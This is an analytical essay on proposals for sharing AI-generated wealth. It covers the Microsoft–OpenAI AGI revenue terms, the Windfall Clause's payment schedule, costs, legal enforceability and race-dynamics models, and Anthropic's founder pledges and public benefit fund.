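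A planned listing would have added to the pressure. OpenAI would have had to tell buyers of its shares that an unnamed panel's verdict could determine whether a fifth of its revenue went to Microsoft. After a listing, investors could also have sued over a declaration of AGI that turned out to be false. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the cap on payments could help OpenAI make a stronger case to investors. The listing therefore explains the cap well, but it is less convincing as the reason for acting in April, because the companies could have made the same change at any time before OpenAI published a prospectus.

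Competition between cloud providers is the explanation that best fits the timing. The Decoder, also citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's plan to offer its products through Amazon prompted the renegotiation, and that Altman and Nadella personally worked out the changes over several weeks. The day after Microsoft gave up exclusivity, Amazon announced that it would sell OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that OpenAI already had arrangements with Google and Amazon, so Microsoft seemed to be approving what OpenAI was already doing.

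The dispute with Amazon was about exclusivity, which does not by itself explain why the companies also removed AGI from the revenue-share terms. The two changes were probably linked in the bargaining. Once Microsoft gave up exclusivity immediately, the panel's main remaining role was to decide when OpenAI could stop paying. Microsoft had just made a large concession and would have wanted to protect those payments from an AGI declaration, while OpenAI wanted a limit on the total. Capped payments until 2030 gave each company something it wanted without requiring them to agree on what AGI was.

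## The Windfall Clause and what a signatory would owe

A signatory to the Windfall Clause would owe money based on its profits, whatever their source. Unlike the AGI clause, it would not require anyone to decide whether AGI exists.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). A firm would distribute its profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and distribute everything above that evenly among all of humanity. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a firm almost nothing, because any one firm was very unlikely to reach the ceiling.

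His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) liked the idea but did little with it, because they were unsure that directors could legally promise away shareholders' money. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe recalled that FHI asked him to research the law when he was an intern there in 2018. He then wrote the proposal with Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe. They published a short paper in December 2019 and a full report in 2020. By then O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which had helped fund the research, as O'Keefe and colleagues disclosed.

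*The Windfall Clause* proposes using the money to support people who lose their jobs to AI and to spread AI's profits beyond the shareholders of a few firms, in the hope of making the transition less turbulent. It also suggests that signing would set a useful example even if no firm ever had to pay.

O'Keefe and colleagues defined a windfall as yearly profit of at least about 1% of gross world product (GWP), and called it "unlikely, but not implausible". They argued that AI might come to do most paid work and that a handful of firms already had most of the talent, data and computing power. These are good reasons not to rule out a windfall, but they do not show how likely one is. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that nobody really knew how much wealth AGI would create and that economists had hardly studied the question.

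A windfall is also more likely for the industry than for any particular firm. If ten signatories each had a 1% chance of a windfall and only one could succeed, there would be a 10% chance that one of them had to pay.

### Six requirements and four brackets

O'Keefe and colleagues call the schedule of payments the windfall function. They set six requirements for it:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily check whether a firm has paid what it owes.
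- Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy at the time.
- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivated the clause.
- Pre-windfall commitment: a firm starts making small payments as it approaches a windfall.
- Incentive alignment: a firm that earns more profit always keeps more.
- Competitiveness: signing does not put a firm too far behind rivals that have not signed.

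Bostrom's version fails the fifth requirement because a firm at his ceiling would keep nothing from another dollar of profit, so it would lose nothing by spending that dollar on nicer offices. The fourth requirement has a legal purpose as well as a practical one, because a company that had made small payments for years would find it hard to argue that it never meant the promise to be binding.

The illustrative function from O'Keefe and colleagues has four brackets. The last column shows how much of its total profit a firm would owe at the top of each bracket.

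| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit in this bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 46.8% |

The rates are marginal, as in most income taxes, so each applies only to the profit inside its bracket. With GWP at $120 trillion, the 20% bracket starts at $1.2 trillion. A firm that earned exactly that would owe 1% of the $1.08 trillion above the first threshold, or $10.8 billion, and 20 cents on its next dollar of profit. If the 20% rate instead applied to the firm's whole profit once it passed $1.2 trillion, that one dollar would raise the bill to $240 billion, and the firm would have a strong incentive to keep its profit just below the threshold.

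In the first worked example, a firm's profit is 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9%, and 20% on the remaining 1%. As a share of GWP, that is

0.009% + 0.2% = 0.209%,

which is a little over 10% of its profit.

The second example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion. (Both figures are in 2010 dollars, and the GWP forecast came from the OECD.) The firm owes:

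- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, or 9.8% of its profit. That is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

Because the thresholds are percentages of GWP, a firm would owe more on the same profit if the world economy were smaller. With a GWP of $120 trillion, the same $5 trillion profit would be more than 4% of GWP, and the firm would owe about $771 billion.

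O'Keefe and colleagues chose rates that companies would recognize. The 1% rate matches what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is just below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. They found no firm in history that had reached the 20% bracket. In 2018 Apple earned about 0.07% of GWP. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned about $111 billion, or 0.13%, so it would have owed roughly $250 million. (Both profit figures are after tax. The clause uses profit before tax, so Aramco would really have owed more.)

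### What the promise costs on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what the pledge would cost a firm that signed in 2019. They gave the firm a 1% chance of reaching the example's $5 trillion by 2060, which they considered optimistic. If it did, it would owe $488.12 billion every year forever, and otherwise nothing. They chose 2060 because AI researchers in a survey had given 2061 as their median date for AI that outperforms humans at all economically relevant tasks.

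A debt due in 41 years costs much less than one due today, because a firm can invest a smaller sum now and let it grow. O'Keefe and colleagues discounted future payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms. In billions of dollars, their formula for the present cost is

Σ 488.12 × (1 − 0.1)ᵗ, summed from t = 41 to infinity.

This comes to $64.9 billion. With a 1% chance of having to pay, the expected cost is $649 million.

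The formula mistakenly multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1, or multiplying by about 0.909. The difference is tiny for one year but large after 41 years.

| | As printed | Standard discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2019 of $1 due in 2060 | 1.33 cents | 2.01 cents |
| Value in 2060 of $1 a year for ever, starting then | $10 | $11 |
| Present cost if the windfall were certain | $64.9 billion | $107.9 billion |
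| Expected cost at a 1% chance | $649 million | $1.08 billion |

The corrected cost is 66% higher. O'Keefe and colleagues had concluded that the clause would cost only 60% more than the gifts of Gilead Sciences, a drug company that was the largest corporate donor of 2015. With the correction, it would cost 160% more.

But that comparison makes the clause look too expensive, because Gilead gave its $414 million (in 2010 dollars) in 2015 alone, while the $1.08 billion covers the commitment for all future years. Spread over those years at 10%, the $1.08 billion comes to about $98 million a year, less than a quarter of what Gilead gave.

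A second problem makes a bigger difference than the wrong formula. The payments are in 2010 dollars, so they already exclude inflation, but a company's cost of capital normally includes it. If inflation is 2%, the matching discount rate is about 7.8% and the expected cost rises to $3 billion. That is still only about 5% of Apple's 2018 profit, so the argument holds after both corrections for a large, profitable firm with a remote chance of a windfall.

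The argument is much weaker for a firm that expects a windfall soon. If the first payment comes after 10 years instead of 41, with standard discounting at 10% and everything else unchanged, the expected cost rises to about $21 billion. If the chance of a windfall is also raised to 10%, the cost is about $207 billion. Altman said in February 2026 that OpenAI thought AGI was near, and a company that believed this would struggle to justify telling its shareholders that the pledge would cost almost nothing.

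In the example, the firm promises 9.8% of a possible stream of profits, so signing costs 9.8% of whatever that stream is worth today. This holds for any date, probability or discount rate, so the mistake in the formula doesn't affect it. A distant chance of $5 trillion a year was presumably a small part of Apple's value in 2019. But such a chance may be most of what investors in an AGI start-up are paying for, in which case signing could cost them nearly a tenth of the value of their stake.

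### Why the signing date matters in Delaware

O'Keefe and colleagues concentrated on the law of Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Directors there have a fiduciary duty to act in the company's interests, and giving away its money looks like a breach. But under the business judgment rule, courts generally uphold a decision if the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves reasonably and rationally believed that it would help the company. Directors could defend the Windfall Clause by arguing that it would earn goodwill among employees, customers and governments.

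Delaware courts also require a donation to be reasonable in size. They take guidance from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. A windfall payment might be far more than that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, as it would judge any other risky decision. Under that approach, a 1% chance of a huge payment in 2060 would count as a modest gift.

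They compare the clause to stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. He used them in 2012 and 2013 to buy 120 million shares at six cents each, for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company. But a court would value the options as of the date Facebook granted them, when they were worth very little.

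The analogy works for the cost but is weaker for the benefit. Facebook gave Zuckerberg options to keep him working to raise the value of its shares. A signatory to the Windfall Clause gets goodwill, which is harder to measure, and its board would need some evidence that the goodwill was worth $1 billion or more.

The payments may also be easier to defend in hindsight than O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. The payment in their example is 9.8% of profit, just inside the 10% guide. Under their function, a payment exceeds 10% of profit only when the firm earns more than about 1.9% of GWP. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case they found on the size of gifts, the court approved a settlement that included a museum donation the parties valued at between 7% and 17% of the company's net income. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that the museum bore a director's name and more or less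 housed his personal art collection. A windfall payment would not reach 17% of profit until the firm earned about 6.4% of GWP.

Shareholders would also have little time to object. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a Delaware case about a ten-year shipping contract signed in 1986. The court found that a suit brought in 1990 was too late because the three-year limit ran from the signing, even though the company was still making payments. On that precedent, shareholders who waited for the windfall before suing would almost certainly miss the deadline.

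Nobody has tested the legal case on a promise as unusual as the Windfall Clause, and O'Keefe accepted that a Delaware court might invent a new doctrine for it. The case also gets weaker as a windfall gets closer. A public benefit corporation such as OpenAI would depend less on this case because it already has a public purpose. Chinese company law encourages corporate giving, and the law of the Cayman Islands, where Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are incorporated, seems broadly similar to Delaware's. O'Keefe and colleagues stressed that they were not experts on Chinese or Cayman law.

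### Shares, market value and caps

O'Keefe said in the interview that he would be very surprised if the illustrative function were the right one. He increasingly favored a trigger based on the company's market value. A firm can reduce its profit by spending more or moving money around, but its managers have little reason to push down its share price. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova also calls the original proposal "likely insufficient", partly because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, a project that grew out of the proposal.

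The drawback is that a company such as OpenAI can have a very high market value and no profit, so it would have to borrow or sell shares to pay a cash bill. It might also pay during a boom and then never earn the profits investors expected.

Paying in shares would solve the cash problem. The firm could give a charity bonds that turn into shares only after a windfall. The conversion would dilute existing shareholders and give the charity part of all later profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that new investors could have a claim ahead of the charity's, which would help a signatory keep raising money. They recommended non-voting shares because a transfer of control would create further legal duties for the board. The warrant that OpenAI's Foundation received in 2025 similarly pays in shares, and only after a very large rise in the share price.

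Shares have their own weakness, because somebody has to choose the right companies early. Yelizarova points out that the gains from AI may be split among laboratories, cloud providers, chipmakers and ordinary companies that quietly automate their work.

Another variant would cap the total dividends on each share and send the rest to the clause's beneficiaries, much as OpenAI's 2019 structure did. This would limit how much individual shareholders could make more directly than a charge on the company's profit would. But some shareholders could eventually reach the cap, after which they would receive no more dividends and have little reason to care how much the company earned.

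O'Keefe and colleagues also considered asking less of firms that are more likely to earn a windfall. This would even out the expected cost of signing across firms, but the firm most likely to pay would then owe the smallest share of its profits.

### Who would spend the money

A government could tax a windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues were open to that. They preferred a private promise mainly because money pledged by contract can go anywhere in the world. The leading AI companies are in a few rich countries, and each of those countries would spend most of the tax on its own citizens.

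The other party to the contract would be a distributor, an organization that receives the money and passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted distributors to be effective, accountable and legitimate in the eyes of the people they served, but also acceptable to the firms. These aims conflict. For example, experts might find the most effective projects, but they would be unelected. The full report includes sketches of three possible distributors.

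A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to direct grants to where the money would do the most good. To prevent corruption, the fund could require several managers to approve each grant and bar them from approving grants that mainly benefited their own countries. It could also let an outside party, not just a state attorney general, sue managers who misused the money.

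An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to goals that governments had already agreed on, such as the United Nations' development goals. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives could share control of the fund. It would need expertise in AI, so the firm that paid into it could also help spend the money.

The third design, the Windfall Trust, would make every living person an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe worked on it with Anthony Aguirre and Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. A single trust with eight billion beneficiaries would be hard to manage, so he suggested one trust for every 100,000 people, or about 80,000 in total. Equal payments are simple and hard to corrupt, though O'Keefe and colleagues noted that some health programs, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good per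 dollar than cash.

Equal shares would also be small. If the firm in the second example paid its $488 billion to ten billion people, each would receive about $49 a year. This raises some doubt about whether the function meets its own requirement of adequacy. Replacing the wages of people who lost their jobs to AI would take many such firms or much higher rates.

The Windfall Trust is the only one of the three sketches known to have become a project. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the institute was turning it into a separate nonprofit in late 2024. It is now planned as a permanent fund that belongs to all of humanity and pays out its income, starting with the most economically vulnerable. A permanent fund would pay even less at first. If it earned 4% a year, one payment of $488 billion would produce about $20 billion a year, enough to give $2 to each of ten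 billion people or $20 to each of the poorest billion.

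## Would AI firms sign a windfall pledge and keep it?

### Reasons to sign

The Windfall Clause is voluntary, so it can only work if firms see some advantage in signing. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that a pledge would earn public goodwill, help a firm recruit researchers who care about its conduct, and make governments less likely to seize its assets or tax it heavily.

In one study, firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Signing a pledge that may never cost anything would surely lower wages by much less, but a small reduction could cover the pledge's expected cost. In the Oxford example, that cost was about $98 million a year, which a firm with a $5 billion wage bill would recover if signing let it pay its staff 2% less.

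At least one company has also offered part of a fortune to protect the rest. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga earned so much from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalization. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo between $22 million and $109 million (in 2015 dollars) for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

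An AI firm could reason the same way. If AI put millions of people out of work while one company earned trillions, voters would probably demand much of the money anyway, so the firm might lose little by pledging some of it. This is less reassuring for the public, because a firm could use a modest pledge to avoid a larger tax.

A firm starts to gain goodwill when it signs, but it makes large payments only if it earns a windfall. By then, a firm that signed early has already had much of the benefit, so it has a reason to break its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking" because a firm has less and less reason to sign the longer it waits.

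### A race in which safety costs time

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest a motive that could matter even to a firm close to AGI. If every competitor signed, they argue, AI development would become less dangerous, and firms do not want a disaster either. They add the pledge to a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. It has five main quantities:

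- **Capability, c:** how fast a firm could develop the AI if it took no precautions. Each firm's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum.
- **Safety, s:** the probability, from 0 to 1, that the firm's AI causes no disaster if the firm wins. Safety costs speed, so the firm with the highest c − s wins.
- **Enmity, e:** how bad a rival's victory is for a firm. At 0 it is as good as winning, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.
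- **Pledged share, τ:** the fraction of the prize that the winner donates.
- **Donation enmity, d:** how bad it is for a firm that the prize goes to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity. At 0 the firm values donated money as much as money it keeps, and at 1 donated money is worth nothing to it.

Winning without a disaster is worth 1, losing without one is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's safety is s, the probability of avoiding a disaster, then the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

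Suppose the leader's capability is 0.25 above the runner-up's and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could win by setting its own safety just under 0.75. Its payoff would be almost 0.75, compared with 0.5 for losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.5, where overtaking stops being worthwhile. To win, the runner-up would then have to drop its safety to just under 0.25, for a payoff slightly below the 0.25 it gets by losing. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

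A pledge changes the payoffs to

winner: (1 − τd)s

loser: [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)]s.

The gap between winning and losing shrinks from es to (1 − τ)es. Since both firms benefit equally from the donated part, the runner-up usually has less to gain from cutting safety, and the leader can be safer. If the winner has to donate everything, winning and losing are worth the same, so neither firm has a reason to cut safety.

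### Two worked cases

In one example, two firms with a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5 must decide on the pledge before they know their capabilities. Without a pledge, the average risk of disaster is about 23%. Each firm has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.77 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.58. A full pledge removes the risk and gives each firm 1 − d, where d is donation enmity. Both gain by signing if d is no more than about 0.42.

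The limit rises as the race gets more dangerous. With five firms and everything else unchanged, the risk is 45%, each firm expects only 0.33, and a full pledge is attractive up to a donation enmity of 0.67.

Firms that already know each other's capabilities can agree on a smaller pledge. In the earlier example, the leader was 0.25 ahead and its safety was 0.5. If donation enmity is also 0.5, a pledge of two thirds is just enough for full safety.

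| | No pledge | Pledge of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.5 | 1 |
| Risk of disaster | 50% | 0% |
| Leader's payoff | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Runner-up's payoff | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The pledge cuts the prize's value to the leader by a third but doubles the leader's chance of avoiding disaster, so both firms are better off.

### How far the result can be trusted

The result assumes a race with one winner, a disaster that would wipe out every firm's payoff, and no way to earn a windfall without risking that disaster. A company that made its windfall safely, perhaps by selling chips, would get no safety benefit from its donation.

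Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays what it pledged, and that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. The second condition ensures that no firm is bound while its rivals are not, but it also lets any single firm block the pledge. If ten firms each had an independent 90% chance of signing, there would be only about a 35% chance that all ten signed.

The least realistic part of the model is donation enmity. A limit of 0.42 means that a firm must value a dollar it gives away at least 58% as much as a dollar it keeps. Some founders may value their favorite causes this much, but few shareholders do. A firm that cared only about its own profit would have a donation enmity of 1. In the model, a pledge would then shrink every payoff by the same proportion and leave the incentive to cut safety unchanged.

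The pledges in these cases are also far larger than the Oxford pledge, which would take about a tenth of a $5 trillion profit. With two firms and a donation enmity of 0.4, a 10% pledge would lower the average risk of disaster only from 23% to 22%.

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they knew who was ahead, but their own equations imply that, with two firms, the leader often would. With a full pledge and a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader's payoff is 0.6. The leader would do better with no pledge whenever its lead is more than 0.3, which happens about 72% of the time. The runner-up would always want to hold the leader to the contract, so the pledge would depend on enforcement.

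A more recent model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), drops the assumption that the winner takes everything. Three labs compete for a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee a win, and a lab that loses keeps its other business. In the main scenario, which is an illustration and not a forecast, the labs race through the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, the chance would be 12%. A common limit on research would lower it to 6%.

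Gan does not include a windfall pledge, but we can roughly estimate its effect from the equations. The prize in the scenario is worth three times each lab's other business. If every lab pledged two thirds of the prize and put no value on the donations, the reward for speed would halve. Gan calculates that halving the reward lowers the risk to 49%. So even selfish labs would slow down in this scenario, because a catastrophe would still destroy the business they had not pledged. A 10% pledge would reduce the reward for speed by only about 5%.

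Gan also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs. A single signatory would probably do little for safety, even if its eventual donations did a great deal of good.

### Who chooses the causes

In the race model, the donations are equally welcome whichever firm makes them. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, points out that the winner's managers might choose the causes. A reader's summary, which Larks endorsed, gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of a firm. Without the clause, the executive can spend 10% of the profits. If the firm has to donate half its profits, the executive can spend only 5% personally but might also decide which causes receive the donated 50%. That could make winning more attractive to someone with strong political views.

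Suppose each chief executive values donations they direct at 0.9 of the prize and donations a rival directs at only 0.4. A full pledge would then lower the value of winning safely from 1 to 0.9 and the value of losing from 0.5 to 0.4. The loser would get 44% of what the winner gets instead of 50%. In the two-firm case, the pledge would raise the risk of disaster from 23% to 25%.

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three distributors that would hold the money outside the firm, which answers much of this objection. Larks replied that no firm seemed to have set up a binding trust of this kind, and that managers would have a lot of influence over its design. The best remedy is Larks's proposal that every firm name the same beneficiaries in advance.

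### Ways to avoid paying

A firm could try to move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting every subsidiary's profits, wherever it earned them. The firm could not lawfully pay the money to shareholders first, because a company must account for its legal debts before it declares a dividend.

It is harder to stop a firm from selling its AI to a company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit. If the AI were worth $6 trillion, a fair price would be the same amount, and the clause would apply to it, so the shareholders would gain nothing by selling.

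This works only if the price reflects what the AI is worth. John Bridge's *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* describes a majority shareholder who thinks there is an 80% chance that one part of the firm will soon trigger the clause, a view hardly anyone else shares. The firm transfers that part to another company in return for shares, then passes those shares to its own shareholders. The price looks ordinary, so little or nothing is due under the clause, and many of the same people still own the AI.

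To undo the sale of the business, the recipient of the donations would have to prove what the business was worth that day, that the firm was at fault, and that the buyer acted in bad faith. English courts generally won't order a firm to break a contract with an honest buyer. The recipient could still claim damages, but the courts ignore losses they regard as "remote speculation". A judge might treat a claim to 1% of world output as too speculative until shortly before the windfall arrived.

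Breaking the promise could be cheaper than keeping it if a court might not enforce it. Suppose a firm owes $500 billion and sees a 40% chance that a court will make it pay in full. Refusing would cost it an expected $200 billion, plus legal fees and damage to its reputation. Bridge acknowledges leaving out reputational costs, which could be large for a firm that depends on a few hundred researchers.

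Several changes would make a pledge easier to enforce. The recipient could take on real duties in return for the pledge, because English courts will not order a firm to keep a promise that is purely a gift. The firm could promise a special class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order the transfer of something unique. The contract could also let experts calculate the damages, although the firm would push to appoint people who were skeptical about AI. Bridge considered having the firm agree in advance that a windfall was not remote speculation, but thought a court would probably strike this out as a penalty.

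Bridge was a law student at the time and shelved the project in 2023, so a specialist might well disagree. The problem also mainly concerns breaches before the windfall. Once a firm has reported the profits, a court has no reason to call them speculative. American law may also make pledges easier to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American courts have traditionally favored promises to charities, even when the charity gave little or nothing in return. But their argument also relies on a firm's duty to perform its contracts in good faith, and Bridge's companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, raises doubts about enforcing such duties in England.

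### A signatory too rich to sue

Even a well-written contract might fail against a firm with trillions of dollars. In the 2020 critique *Jan Leike on the windfall clause*, the AI safety researcher imagines a signatory that earns $11 trillion in a year and would rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape that year's payment. If the drafters had a budget of $10 million, the firm could outspend them by a million to one. Leike found no legal case with a ratio far above a thousand to one. The ratio was below that even in the McLibel case, in which McDonald's reportedly spent millions suing two activists who had about £30,000.

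The $10 trillion figure fits a clause that takes almost everything above $1 trillion. Under the Oxford schedule, with GWP at $120 trillion, the firm would owe just under $2 trillion, so it would have much less reason to fight. A commenter on Leike's critique also pointed out that extra legal spending eventually stops helping. And a charity with a good claim to $2 trillion could probably find lawyers who would work for a share of it. A mistake in the original wording would be more worrying, because the charity could not fix it later without the firm's agreement.

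The firm might also bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract could make the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and share with it any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. These measures would help mainly if the firm still obeyed court orders.

### Investors, taxes and control

Investors may prefer a firm that has made no such promise, a problem OpenAI complained of with its own cap. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested paying new investors before the charity. That would help, but each such funding round would move the charity further back in line, much as new capped investors did to OpenAI's nonprofit.

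Taxation has a great advantage over a pledge because it does not require the firm's signature. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes are often more legitimate than private giving and that firms might be more likely to comply with them. Part of their reply is that a firm that already has a windfall could spend heavily to defeat a new tax, while a pledge would already be in place. But the firm could also spend heavily to attack the pledge, which reduces the advantage of having one in place early.

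The better argument for the pledge is still its global reach. A tax on an American AI company is probably more dependable for Americans, but people in Kenya or Bangladesh would have more to gain from a pledge that named them as beneficiaries.

A firm might also owe both the pledge and a tax, and Larks notes that nothing stops the combined rate from exceeding 100%. If a firm in the clause's 50% bracket also faced a 60% corporate tax and could deduct no more donations, it would owe $1.10 on each extra dollar it earned. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively propose that a suitable tax should replace the pledge. A fair global tax would qualify but a badly designed national one would not, and they suggest that an independent body could decide which taxes do. The firm would have a strong interest in who sat on that body, since its decisions could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

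Neither the pledge nor a tax determines who controls the AI. Under the Oxford schedule, a firm that earned 10% of a $120 trillion world economy would donate about $2.2 trillion, keep $9.8 trillion, and still decide what its systems did and who could use them. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately left control for others to study. People who mainly fear poverty after AGI could reasonably accept this, but it leaves out the main problem for those who fear that one company will become more powerful than governments.

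### No signatories so far

No major AI company appears to have signed a windfall pledge. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether one would do so by 2025. The 121 forecasters had put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved as "No" on February 1, 2025.

This is weak evidence that firms would refuse a good offer, because nobody has offered them a finished contract. But the cheapest time to sign may have passed while people worked on the details, at least for firms that now think AGI is near.

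The closest thing to a signed pledge, OpenAI's own cap on investor returns, was binding and still lasted only six years.

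## Founders' pledges and public funds that need no windfall

### What Anthropic's co-founders promised

Some promises to share AI wealth don't depend on extreme profits. The largest come from Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that makes the Claude models. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which said that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He said he was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026). He also criticized rich people in technology who regard philanthropy as inevitably fraudulent or useless, calling that attitude "cynical and nihilistic" (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*).

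The wording changed slightly in October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The filing, as quoted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), describes a pledge of 80% of the founders' "personal equity in Anthropic". For people whose fortunes are nearly all Anthropic shares, the two wordings mean much the same today, but they might not in 20 years. A founder could sell half her shares, keep the cash and then donate 80% of the rest, which would be only 40% of her original stake.

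She would also be free to donate nothing. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. The founders could give to charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds, accounts that hold donations until the donor recommends where to send them. The pledges have no trigger to argue about, but they also have no set recipient who could complain if the money never came.

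The pledges by Anthropic's founders look much weaker than OpenAI's cap on investor returns, which was a contract, but the difference may be smaller in practice. OpenAI removed the cap partly because new investors wanted ordinary shares. Anthropic's founders are promising their own property, so they don't need investors to agree, and the risk is instead that they will change their minds.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, or roughly 240 million each, according to the filing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). The 80% they have pledged was worth $112 billion at the $83 a share that buyers paid in the November share sale (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Sataua's estimate a month earlier, based on the last private funding round, was $79 billion. At the closing price on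 November 23, the pledged shares were worth about $118 billion. The pledge covers about 8% of the company.

None of this money is available yet. The founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year after the sale, but can sell some after about six months. Even then, giving away $112 billion takes a long time. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of peril around AI to make these donors act with more urgency.

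### Giving away shares without losing votes

Amodei argued in his essay that people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the 80% pledge covers only their wealth.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders keep control through a company they own together, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. This share pays no dividends, and its voting power stays the same however many ordinary shares the founders give away. To remain a member of the holding company, a founder has to keep only 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the time of the sale, and one who fulfilled the pledge would still have 20%.

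The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The founders' special vote lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

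Separating votes from wealth in this way has an advantage, because Anthropic's founders don't have to put off donating to keep control. But the pledge changes almost nothing about who directs a very powerful AI company.

### A fund that Anthropic owns

In October, Anthropic itself announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which starts with 5% of the company's shares. The fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 each. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions as possible uses large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", such as workers affected by AI.

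The board may, at its discretion, add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is $83 a share, which would put the next step at $124.50. The published wording allows two schedules after that. If each 50% rise builds on the one before, the following steps come at about $187 and $280, and a tenfold rise in the share price takes the fund to 15% of the company. If every step is half of the original $83, they come at $166 and $207.50, and a tenfold rise takes the fund to 41%. Both percentages ignore dilution and assume that the board approves every addition. Anthropic seems far more likely to have meant the first schedule, since shareholders would hardly have welcomed the second.

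Anthropic also owns the fund outright, as a limited liability company. It says this form makes it easier to switch between kinds of giving, which is probably true. It also means that Anthropic still holds the shares and no outside charity has a claim to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that such companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations. Ohio State University accounting chair Brian Mittendorf warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to judge. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations and has promised to publish more about its governance.

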